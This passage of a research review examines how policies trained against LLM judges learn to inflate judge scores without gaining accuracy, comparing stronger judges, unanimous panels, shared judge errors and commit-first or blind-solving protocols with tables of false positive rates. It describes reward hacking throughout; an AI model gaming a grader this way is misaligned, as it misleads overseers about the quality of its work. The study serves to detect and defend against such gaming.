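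Some judges are much less sensitive to the wording of their instructions, at least when they have a reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges of reasoning problems, giving each judge the correct answer along with the response. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to give partial credit and forgive minor errors reduced the accuracy of its one-word verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%, as it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

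The three best judges in *SLMJury* wrongly accepted answers more often than they wrongly rejected them, even though they were given the correct answer. They were right about 89% of the time, and about 60% to 65% of their errors were false acceptances, so they wrongly accepted around 7 of every 100 answers and wrongly rejected around 4. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, that would mean an FPR of 28%. The true figure may be lower, because the checking program marks any answer it can't parse as wrong, even if the judge was right to accept it. The results don't show how often the same judges would err without a reference.

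### Does the risk score predict the gap?

The size comparison tests Zhou's risk score, which is the FPR before training multiplied by (1 − accuracy). The gap before training can't exceed this score, so the gap must have grown by at least the final gap minus the score.

| Parameters | Risk score | Gap after self-play | Minimum growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.552 | 0.635 | 0.083 |
| 4 billion | 0.453 | 0.609 | 0.156 |
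| 8 billion | 0.300 | 0.620 | 0.320 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.531 | 0.180 |

The score ranks the 8-billion-parameter model as the safest, but that model ended with the second-largest gap. Across the four models, the score orders four of the six pairs correctly, while 1 − accuracy alone orders five correctly. This is a small test, and the difference between the 4-billion and 8-billion models' gaps is too small to mean much, but there is no sign here that including the FPR improves the ranking.

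The score is even worse at predicting how much training adds to the gap. Ranking the models by score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by minimum growth. This is partly arithmetic, because the final gaps are similar and a model that starts with a large gap has less left to add. The 8-billion-parameter model's judge accepted the smallest share of wrong answers before training (44%) and the largest afterwards (93%). The low initial rate reduced the score but left more room for the rate to rise during training.

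A strict judge doesn't always fail like this. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, it accepted only 13% of wrong ones at first, and self-play inflated its scores less than Qwen's, as the risk score predicts. Chance also affects the size of the gap. All five Gemma runs started from the same model, with a score of about 0.41, but the final gap was 0.37 and 0.40 in the two clean runs and 0.56 to 0.63 in the other three.

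The score is a better guide to the gap before training, which is usually only slightly smaller than the score. It can also identify settings where the gap must be small because the policy is accurate. The gap couldn't exceed 0.164 in the GSM-Plus run with reasoning or 0.107 on TruthfulQA, while it was at least 0.30 for every model in the size comparison. Accuracy alone would have separated those settings just as well.

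A low score is therefore reassuring when it reflects an accurate policy, but much less so when it reflects a strict judge.

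## Do stronger judges or panels of judges catch the errors?

Stronger judges and panels usually accept fewer wrong answers than a small model judging itself, but in self-play they did not stop scores from inflating. Judges not used in training also accepted many of the wrong answers the policy had learned to write. Panels help less than their size suggests because their members tend to make the same mistakes.

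### Re-scoring the self-play answers

Zhou gave the answers from Qwen3-4B's self-play on GSM8K to four other judges: Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from other developers, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which are larger models from the policy's own family. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma accepted an answer only when all three did. These are the rates on the 1,319 test questions before and after training, in the run with the mildest inflation.

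| Judge | FPR | TPR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.964 → 0.965 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.750 → 0.650 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.971 → 0.969 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.945 → 0.935 | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.946 → 0.931 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Unanimous panel | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.749 → 0.638 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

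The other judges' FPRs all rose too, so the policy had not just found a quirk of its own judge. Gemma's FPR had little room to rise because it started at 0.764, so a fairer comparison is the share of the distance to 1 that each FPR covered. This was 73% for the policy's own judge, 65% for Gemma, 60% for Qwen3-8B, 46% for Qwen3-14B and 17% for Llama. Llama's small rise doesn't mean it could identify the wrong answers, because it also accepted fewer correct ones and its discrimination fell to 0.08.

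Qwen3-14B did best after training, but it still accepted 77% of wrong answers. The judges scored before explaining, as in self-play, so the test measures how larger models grade without first working through the problem.

The errors also transferred in the other direction. When Qwen3-4B re-scored answers from three Gemma self-play runs, its FPR rose from 0.345 to 0.617 and 0.638 in the two inflated runs, where Gemma had also become more lenient. It fell to 0.310 in the clean run, where Gemma had not.

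### A stronger judge as the reward

Re-scoring can't show what happens when the stronger judge supplies the reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against seven judges. Each judge answered yes or no in a single token, with a cut-off that accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The policy's accuracy started at 0.33.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
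|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Within each family, the larger judge ended with a lower FPR and harmed the policy's accuracy less. Size was a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with FPRs of 0.47, 0.76 and 0.89. A judge's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones before training was a better guide. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, this ability had a correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) with the rise in FPR during training, measured as a fraction of the largest rise possible.

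Training with even the best judge produced no detectable gain in accuracy. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, this is little evidence about the judge's quality, because training on the answer key produced no detectable gain either. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, training on the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge's average gain exceeded 4 points at any stage of training.

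A stronger judge also reduced inflation in best-of-N selection. With sixteen programs per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, Zhou found a gap of 0.588 when the model judged its own programs and 0.378 when Qwen3-8B judged them. On open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges delayed exploitation and let quality peak higher, but policies exploited all of these judges by the end, including one with 14 billion parameters.

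### A unanimous panel, before and during training

Before training, the self-judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones. The panel, which had to be unanimous to accept an answer, accepted 44% of wrong answers and 75% of correct ones. It was stricter than the self-judge, but told correct answers from wrong ones only about as well.

After training, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in the run shown above and 65% on average over three runs. At the average error rates, its pass rate would have risen by about 17 points, from about 0.50 to 0.67, while accuracy stayed level. The rise for the self-judge was 22 points, so scoring with the panel would have removed only about a quarter of the inflation.

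Adding the other two judges to Llama, the strictest of the three, caught few additional errors. After training, Llama alone accepted 56.8% of wrong answers, and the three judges unanimously accepted 55.2%. On 255 questions, all three accepted the policy's new wrong answer but had not all accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of these, no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the reward. On 128 test questions, averaged over three runs, the panel's FPR rose from 41% to 73%, its discrimination fell from 0.357 to 0.061, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. When the policy was trained on Qwen3-14B's own verdicts, that rate reached only 77%, although this figure comes from one run on the full test set. A policy that must satisfy three judges at once can't rely on the quirks of one, so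 it may learn mistakes that more judges accept.

The panel still overstated accuracy less than the self-judge did. Its error rates imply a gap that grew from about 0.22 to 0.45, if this policy's accuracy on these questions stayed at 0.305, where it was before training. The self-judge's final gap on the same questions was 0.61. But the final gap was only 0.40 when the Qwen policy was trained against Llama alone, so there is no sign that the other two judges helped.

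A panel helped more with code, although Zhou did not optimise against it. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B unanimously accepted 16.4% of wrong programs, compared with 25.7% for Qwen3-8B alone. Here too, the panel probably rejected more correct programs, but Zhou does not report how many.

### Why unanimous acceptance is so common

If the judges made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three accept a wrong answer would be the product of their FPRs. After self-play, that would be:

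0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 0.47

The panel's actual false positive rate (FPR) was 0.55. It unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with the 497 expected if the judges' errors were independent. The gap was larger before training, when the product of the judges' individual FPRs was 0.24 and the panel's actual FPR was 0.44. On code, the product was 0.069 and the actual FPR was 0.164, or 2.4 times as high.

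A unanimous panel's FPR also can't exceed that of its strictest member, which was 0.48 before training and 0.57 afterwards. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel's FPR would be the product of its members' rates, which rose from 0.24 to 0.47. Before and after training, the panel's actual FPR was about 83% of the way from this product to the maximum. By this measure, training did not make the judges' errors more alike, and the panel became more lenient because each member did.

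Dissimilar models can make the same errors as judges if some wrong answers are easier for all of them to accept. Suppose three judges like the one in the earlier example each accept 95% of tidy mistakes and 20% of clumsy ones, with independent verdicts within each kind. If 60% of the mistakes are tidy, each judge has an FPR of 0.65. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.27, but the panel's actual FPR is 0.52 because all three judges accept a tidy mistake 86% of the time. If training raises the share of tidy mistakes to 94%, the panel's FPR rises to 0.81.

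### Does another voting rule help?

Zhou argues that no ordinary voting rule can avoid this weakness. Let *s* be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(*s*) be the probability that judge *i* accepts it. Zhou assumes that qᵢ(*s*) never falls as *s* rises, and that the judges' verdicts are independent once *s* is fixed. The argument covers all monotone rules, including unanimity and majority voting. Under a monotone rule, an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

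As *s* rises, every judge becomes at least as likely to accept. Under a monotone rule, extra votes to accept can't hurt the answer, so the panel also becomes at least as likely to accept it. And since the panel accepts whenever all *n* members do:

probability that the panel accepts ≥ q₁(*s*) · q₂(*s*) · … · qₙ(*s*)

If every judge is nearly certain to accept a wrong answer, the panel is also nearly certain to accept it, whether acceptance requires one vote, a majority or a unanimous vote. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore can't lower the panel's false positive rate.

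The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions only partly fit real judges. The first assumption is that all judges respond to a single signal. After self-play, the correlations between the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.38. A single signal could produce these correlations, but so could several signals that the judges only partly share.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* provides a more direct test, in which Llama-3.2-3B re-scored wrong answers that policies had learned to get past Qwen judges. If a single signal fooled all the judges, Llama's false positive rate should have risen too. On answers learned against Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate rose by only 5% of the distance to 1 for one policy and fell for the other. On answers learned against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges, it rose by 7% to 36% of that distance, although some of the answers learned against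 the 7-billion-parameter judge were correct answers that the checking program had misread. Judges therefore seem to share some weaknesses but not all.

The conclusion also depends on every judge becoming nearly certain to accept the most plausible mistakes. If one judge never accepts more than 10% of any kind of mistake, a panel that requires unanimous acceptance can't either. Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate was still only about 0.5 late in training.

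Finally, the argument assumes that no member has different information, so Zhou's result applies to panels whose members all judge by appearance. A judge that runs the program, sees a reference answer or commits to its own answer first can reject a wrong answer however plausible it looks. One such judge can block a wrong answer if the panel must be unanimous to accept it, but two ordinary judges could outvote it under majority rule.

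### Shared errors in other studies

Studies without any optimisation also find that judges make the same mistakes, including much larger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how often judges pick the better of two responses. They express a panel's size as a number of independent judges:

effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

Ten verdicts from five small open models, each with two prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were far more accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Individually they were right 92% of the time on average,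 and their majority vote was right 93% of the time.

The formula also limits how much adding judges can help, since the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's effective size was 2.2, and by the formula no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of three such data sets. However, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

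Judges can share errors even when they work differently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On 84 of the ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language-model judges gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated Jev's rating 94.8% of the time. A second model of Jev's type gave a similar result, 86.5% against 47.9%. Human raters had disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may not be clear mistakes. The judges' median rating was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's rating.

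A judge from another model family may still be a better choice than the policy itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when those answers resembled what they would have written. Training models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but more useful for checking answers from other families.

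Lu and colleagues did not optimise against their judges, and Zhou's figures suggest that optimisation can remove most of the advantage. After self-play, the verifier gain had fallen from 0.07 to 0.01 for the self-judge, from 0.08 to 0.02 for Llama and from 0.10 to 0.03 for Qwen3-14B.

### What panels and larger judges do achieve

Panels can reduce score inflation and slightly improve selection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five scoring models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Averaging all five scores, rather than using one, reduced inflation (the chosen answer's score minus its true quality) by 0.107 and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), to about 10%. The answers came from a very small model that got only 3% of them right, so the size of this benefit may not carry over to stronger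 models. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average in choosing correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for an answer that is that much better. Comparing the judges therefore exposes an error only when they disagree, and detecting a shared error requires some outside measure of quality.

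The best evidence that much stronger judges catch errors comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged which criteria each answer met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then re-checked the answers, but their verdicts were never used in the reward.

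Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three checkers rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

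The stronger judge also led to a better policy. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. The three checkers could all have missed the same mistakes, so the true proportion of wrongly credited criteria may be higher.

Zhou's judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and neither Zhou nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a panel of frontier models. A policy could exploit the errors that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 share, but no experiment has yet measured how quickly it would find them.

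## Does making the judge answer first prevent it?

Making the judge answer first nearly eliminated over-crediting in Zhou's GSM8K experiments, both when the judge re-scored self-play answers and when its verdicts were the training reward. But the judge's ability to solve the problems limits how well the method can work. In these experiments, the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%.

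### Three protocols

The recompute protocol adds to the ordinary judge's prompt an instruction to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the candidate answer if it is uncertain. The judge can see the candidate answer throughout, and its score still determines the reward.

Under the commit-first protocol, the judge sees the candidate but must write "My answer: ..." before comparing anything. The candidate passes only if it matches that answer. In the pencil problem, a judge that has written 57 therefore rejects 54, even if the working is tidy. In blind solving, the judge sees only the question, and the same matching rule applies.

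| Protocol | Candidate in view? | What decides | FPR after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | Yes | The judge's score | 0.89 |
| Recompute | Yes | The judge's score | 0.719 |
| Commit-first | Yes | A match with the judge's answer | 0.012 |
| Blind solving | No | A match with the judge's answer | 0.010 |

The blind-solving figure comes from all 1,319 test questions and the others from the sample of 128. The commit-first judge accepted about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in that sample, so its true FPR could be as high as 6%. Blind solving accepted about ten of more than 1,000 wrong answers, so its figure is more precise. It also accepted 97% of correct answers, which gives a discrimination of 0.96. Commit-first judging also raised Llama-3.1-8B's discrimination, from 0.08 to 0.91.

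Recompute and commit-first differ both in whether the judge commits to an answer first and in what decides the verdict, although Zhou describes the first as the only difference. A recompute judge can work out 57 and still give 54 a high score. The matching rule in commit-first prevents this, so some of the improvement may come from that rule.

Popular evaluation software doesn't use commit-first judging by default. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the judge configurations supplied with eight evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 configurations where the method could apply made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to recompute the answer with the candidate in view, and Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt by a typing error copied from it.

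### Why the judge has to make the same mistake

Suppose the correct answer is 57 and the policy answers 54. A judge that accepts only matches will accept 54 only if its own answer is 54, which means that it got the question wrong too. Every wrong answer it accepts is therefore a question that it also failed:

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong)

Zhou calls this the independence bound. The inequality holds for any judge that accepts only exact matches, even one that copies the candidate, because copying a wrong answer makes the judge's answer wrong too. Independence makes the bound useful. If the candidate doesn't influence the judge's answer, developers can measure the judge's accuracy by having it solve the questions alone, and that accuracy will still apply when it grades.

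The FPR is the judge's error rate on the questions the policy got wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that match the policy's. Zhou's solver was right on 93% of all questions and 97% of those the policy answered correctly, so it was right on about 92% of the rest. The FPR could therefore be at most about 0.08. The measured FPR was 0.012, so only about one in seven of the judge's errors on these questions matched the policy's.

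Zhou calculates the ceiling from the judge's overall accuracy and gets 0.07. The true ceiling depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong. The difference is small here because the policy gets most questions wrong, but it could be large for a better policy. If the judge and the policy are both right 93% of the time and fail on the same 7% of questions, the judge's accuracy on the policy's failures is zero and the true ceiling is 1.

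### Detecting the candidate's influence

An FPR above the ceiling shows that the judge is not solving the problem independently and then accepting only answers that match its own. The recompute judge accepted about 65 of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the sample, but would have accepted at most six or seven if it had worked that way.

Zhou also uses this excess to calculate the minimum information passing from the candidate to the judge's answer. The excess, Δ, is 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. Seeing the candidate must have raised the chance that the judge's answer matched it by at least Δ on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the two then share at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats of information, or 1.2 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

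As Zhou acknowledges, the calculation assumes that the recompute judge followed its instructions to solve the problem and then compare. A judge that skipped the solving, or that found 57 but accepted 54 anyway, would produce the same excess. In either case, the candidate would have influenced the verdict without changing any solution the judge had worked out.

### Independence or extra computation?

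In self-play, the ordinary judge had only 256 tokens and wrote its score first. If the recompute judge replied in the same format, it may never have recomputed anything in writing.

Answer-first judges had larger token budgets in the experiments for which Zhou reports them. In the Gemma runs, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge still had 256. On code, an answer-first judge had up to 24,576 tokens for its own solution. Zhou gives no budget for the commit-first test on GSM8K, but the results suggest that the judge could reason there too. It committed to the correct answer 97% of the time, whereas the same model was right only about 20% of the time as a policy that had to answer without first showing any working.

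The drop from 0.719 to 0.012 therefore probably combines the effects of the judge's independence, extra reasoning and the matching rule. Separating them would require testing an ordinary judge that sees the candidate answer and has the same reasoning budget. Zhou does not report this test for GSM8K.

Other studies suggest that reasoning helps but isn't enough. Lu and colleagues gave every judge up to 8,192 tokens to reason before its verdict, and models still gained least from checking their own work. One likely reason is that strong reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

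In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers from three weaker ones, reasoning step by step. On GSM8K, the judges' pass rates exceeded true accuracy by only 1 to 7 points, compared with 51 points for Zhou's judge before any training. Some of that difference probably comes from the policies, which could reason and so made fewer mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, the excess was 11 to 22 points. Most judges were also bad at grading wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves, as Qwen3-4B was on GSM8K.

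### Blind solving as the training reward

Zhou repeated the Qwen3-4B self-play loop with blind solving, in which the judge answers first, as the reward. Over three runs, each tested before and after training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the true false positive rate below about 1%. The count may leave some wrong answers out, because six tests at the policy's usual accuracy on this sample would contain about 540. With the ordinary reward, the false positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89.

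The low false positive rate follows largely from the protocol. The judge never reads the policy's working, so making that working more persuasive does not increase the reward. The policy can increase its reward only by changing its final answer to match the judge's.

Accuracy stayed flat with blind solving, but training with the answer key raised it by only about 3 points in the same loop, so the flat result is weak evidence about how well models can learn from blind solving. The runs show that the reward resists inflation, but whether it could match an answer key in a setup with more room for improvement remains untested.

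Zhou also used blind solving to train Gemma-3-12B, with Qwen3-4B as the solver. These are the results on 256 test questions for the three runs that Zhou trained with both rewards.

| Run | Pass rate, ordinary reward | Pass rate, blind solving | Accuracy, blind solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.246 → 0.211 | 0.242 → 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.246 → 0.258 | 0.242 → 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.246 → 0.231 | 0.242 → 0.231 |

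The blind solver's pass rate stayed within one question of true accuracy, and its only false positive was on an ambiguous question. On the full test set, its false positive rate in the first run was 0.0047 before training and 0.0065 afterwards. However, the third run showed no inflation under the ordinary reward either, so only two of the three runs could test whether blind solving prevents it.

These runs changed the judge from Gemma to Qwen as well as changing the protocol. But Qwen3-4B accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from the two inflated runs when it scored them in the ordinary way, and only 0.5% and 1.0% of the same answers when it solved the problems blind. The difference in token budgets is still a possible explanation.

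In both sets of runs, the solver's answers were right 93% of the time, so the policy trained against something close to an answer key, though no person had to write one. In the Qwen runs, the solver was the same model as the policy and was better mainly because it could reason. A developer could get a much larger gain by letting the policy reason too. Blind solving is more useful when the solver has an advantage that the policy can't be given, such as a larger model or more time than the finished product allows.

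### When the judge can't solve the problem

On code, answering first helped one judge but not another. Zhou had Qwen3 judges write their own solution before grading the 1,920 LiveCodeBench programs from the best-of-N test. The judges sketched an algorithm in one version and wrote a complete program in a control. These are the gaps with sixteen programs per problem.

| Judge's parameters | Ordinary judging | Sketch first | Complete program first |
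|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| 4 billion | Not reported | 0.308 | Not reported |
| 8 billion | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| 14 billion | Not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Most of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's own solutions were wrong, so they were a poor standard for comparison. When it answered first, its gap grew by 0.049, which is small next to the uncertainty in its original gap (95% interval 0.51 to 0.67). The 8-billion-parameter judge's gap shrank by 0.15 (interval 0.06 to 0.24), and for single programs it fell to zero. Zhou infers a capability threshold and says that answering first helps every larger judge. Only these two judges have a figure for ordinary judging, so the evidence places the threshold somewhere between them, but we can't tell how much the other two gained.

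Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold when they gave judges their own earlier answers as references. On MMLU-Pro, using these references beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ on other data sets.

Even a frontier model can be on the wrong side of the threshold for a task that looks easy. Gozel had Claude Opus 4.8 grade short Python functions written by Claude Sonnet 5. Each run produced twelve batches of eight programs, and the two best from each batch were the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from the judge and half from unit tests that the search could use. Gozel counted a program as over-credited if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

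| Task | Over-credited programs out of 96, ordinary judging (two runs) | Over-credited programs out of 96, commit-first (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging number intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the winning programs wrongly merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Under commit-first judging, the judge's own solution was correct and the errors disappeared. On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the final programs also passed exactly two-thirds, but the judge gave them an average score of 0.99. The other run mostly recovered. Two more tasks were so easy that no gap appeared under ordinary judging.

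Gozel's judge solved each task once, before any grading, and compared every program with that solution, so a single mistake in the solution affected the whole search. A judge that solved the task afresh for each program would sometimes avoid the mistake, but would need much more computation.

Gozel suggests testing a judge beforehand by having it solve the tasks several times and running hidden tests on its solutions. With three attempts per task, this cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus failed the duration task every time, and commit-first judging was indeed unsafe there. But it solved the interval task only once, and commit-first judging worked in both runs. If its true success rate was one in three, it had only about a one in nine chance of solving the task in both runs, so three attempts are too few for a reliable test. The much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three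 times, and as an ordinary judge it over-credited only 4 of 96 programs.

### When the policy and the judge make the same mistakes

The independence bound gives little protection when the policy and the judge are equally able and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, gives one tempting wrong answer 60% of the time, and spreads the other 10% over many answers. If this model is both the policy and the blind solver, a correct answer passes 30% of the time and the tempting wrong one passes 60% of the time. The FPR is about 0.51, below the ceiling of 0.70, but discrimination is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so training on these verdicts would make the tempting wrong answer more common.

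In this situation, blind solving rewards agreement between two attempts by the same model, much like majority voting. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a policy's most common answer pushes that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Removing these wrong answers from training stabilised a policy's performance in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), which suggests that they are the main cause of the collapses seen under majority voting.

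Freezing the judge would limit the damage, because its errors couldn't grow along with the policy's. Consistent with this, Shafayat and colleagues found that training was more stable when they kept the base policy's majority answers fixed. But the policy could still learn the frozen judge's original errors.

Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option more often than expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, as did models from the same developer.

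How much this matters depends heavily on the pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated attempts by four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Among comparisons where at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. If one model judged the other by first solving the questions blind, its FPR would be at least this high, because the FPR excludes cases where only the judge is wrong. With the worst pair, the judge would accept at least 46.5% of the wrong answers. Matching wrong answers should be rarer when the answer is a number than when there are only four options.

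Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the method. The GSM8K experiments were a favourable case because the policy's errors came mostly from answering without reasoning and the solver's from faulty reasoning.

### When answers can't be matched exactly

Exact matching works for whole numbers, but two correct programs rarely have the same text. In the code experiments, the judge therefore still had to decide whether the candidate program was correct after writing its own solution. This gave the candidate another chance to influence the verdict, which may be one reason a gap of more than 0.2 remained even for the larger judges.

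A correct solution to compare against may not be enough for a judge to catch errors in a proof. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that GPT-OSS, a much weaker model, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution did not fix this, and neither did taking a majority of five verdicts. Even if GPT-5 had first written a perfect proof itself, it would still have had the same difficulty comparing the two.

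Zhou suggests that, for open-ended tasks, judges could commit to a rubric or to executable tests instead, but leaves this to future work. In the closest experiment, *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), judges commit to recorded evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose the better of two answers. In one version, the judge first recorded evidence about both answers, and a second call chose between them from that record alone. Agreement with human preferences was 4.3 points lower for Claude and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5 than when the judge wrote the evidence and the verdict in a single call. Swapping the order of the answers also changed the verdict more often.

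The result doesn't show that committing to a rubric would fail, because Singh's record describes the candidates, whereas a commit-first judge writes its own answer. The loss probably occurred because the record left out details the judge needed to decide. For open-ended work, a commit-first judge would probably have to reread the candidate when applying its rubric, and a persuasive candidate could then influence how the judge applies each criterion.

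## What happens on open-ended tasks with no answer key?

On open-ended tasks, policies also learn to raise a judge's score without improving, but the inflation is harder to measure because no program can count the correct answers. Researchers usually use the design described earlier, in which they train against one judge and measure with a stronger "gold" judge. A falling gold score is a warning sign, but a rising one doesn't prove that the improvement is real, because a policy can learn to write responses that both judges overrate.

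### Training against one judge and measuring with another

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored, from 0 to 9, responses to a wide range of instructions, which produced about 164,000 training examples. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Some of these judges output a score directly, and others reason first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

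Finally, they trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using these judges as the reward. At intervals during training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 test prompts. Because the training judges had learned from the gold judge, any gap between their scores and the gold judge's reflects imperfect imitation rather than different standards.

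Most policies trained with judges that scored directly reached the maximum training reward of 9. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply, and the fall came later with larger judges. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the largest judge. The first was a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. They tested four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 on the Llama policy, and the gold score fell with all of them. The second was to give the training judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge. The rubrics made the training judge more accurate, but the policies still exploited it.

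### When both judges accept the same bad responses

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first, the gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, until both judges were giving the policies very high scores. Based on the scores alone, reasoning judges would seem to have solved the problem.

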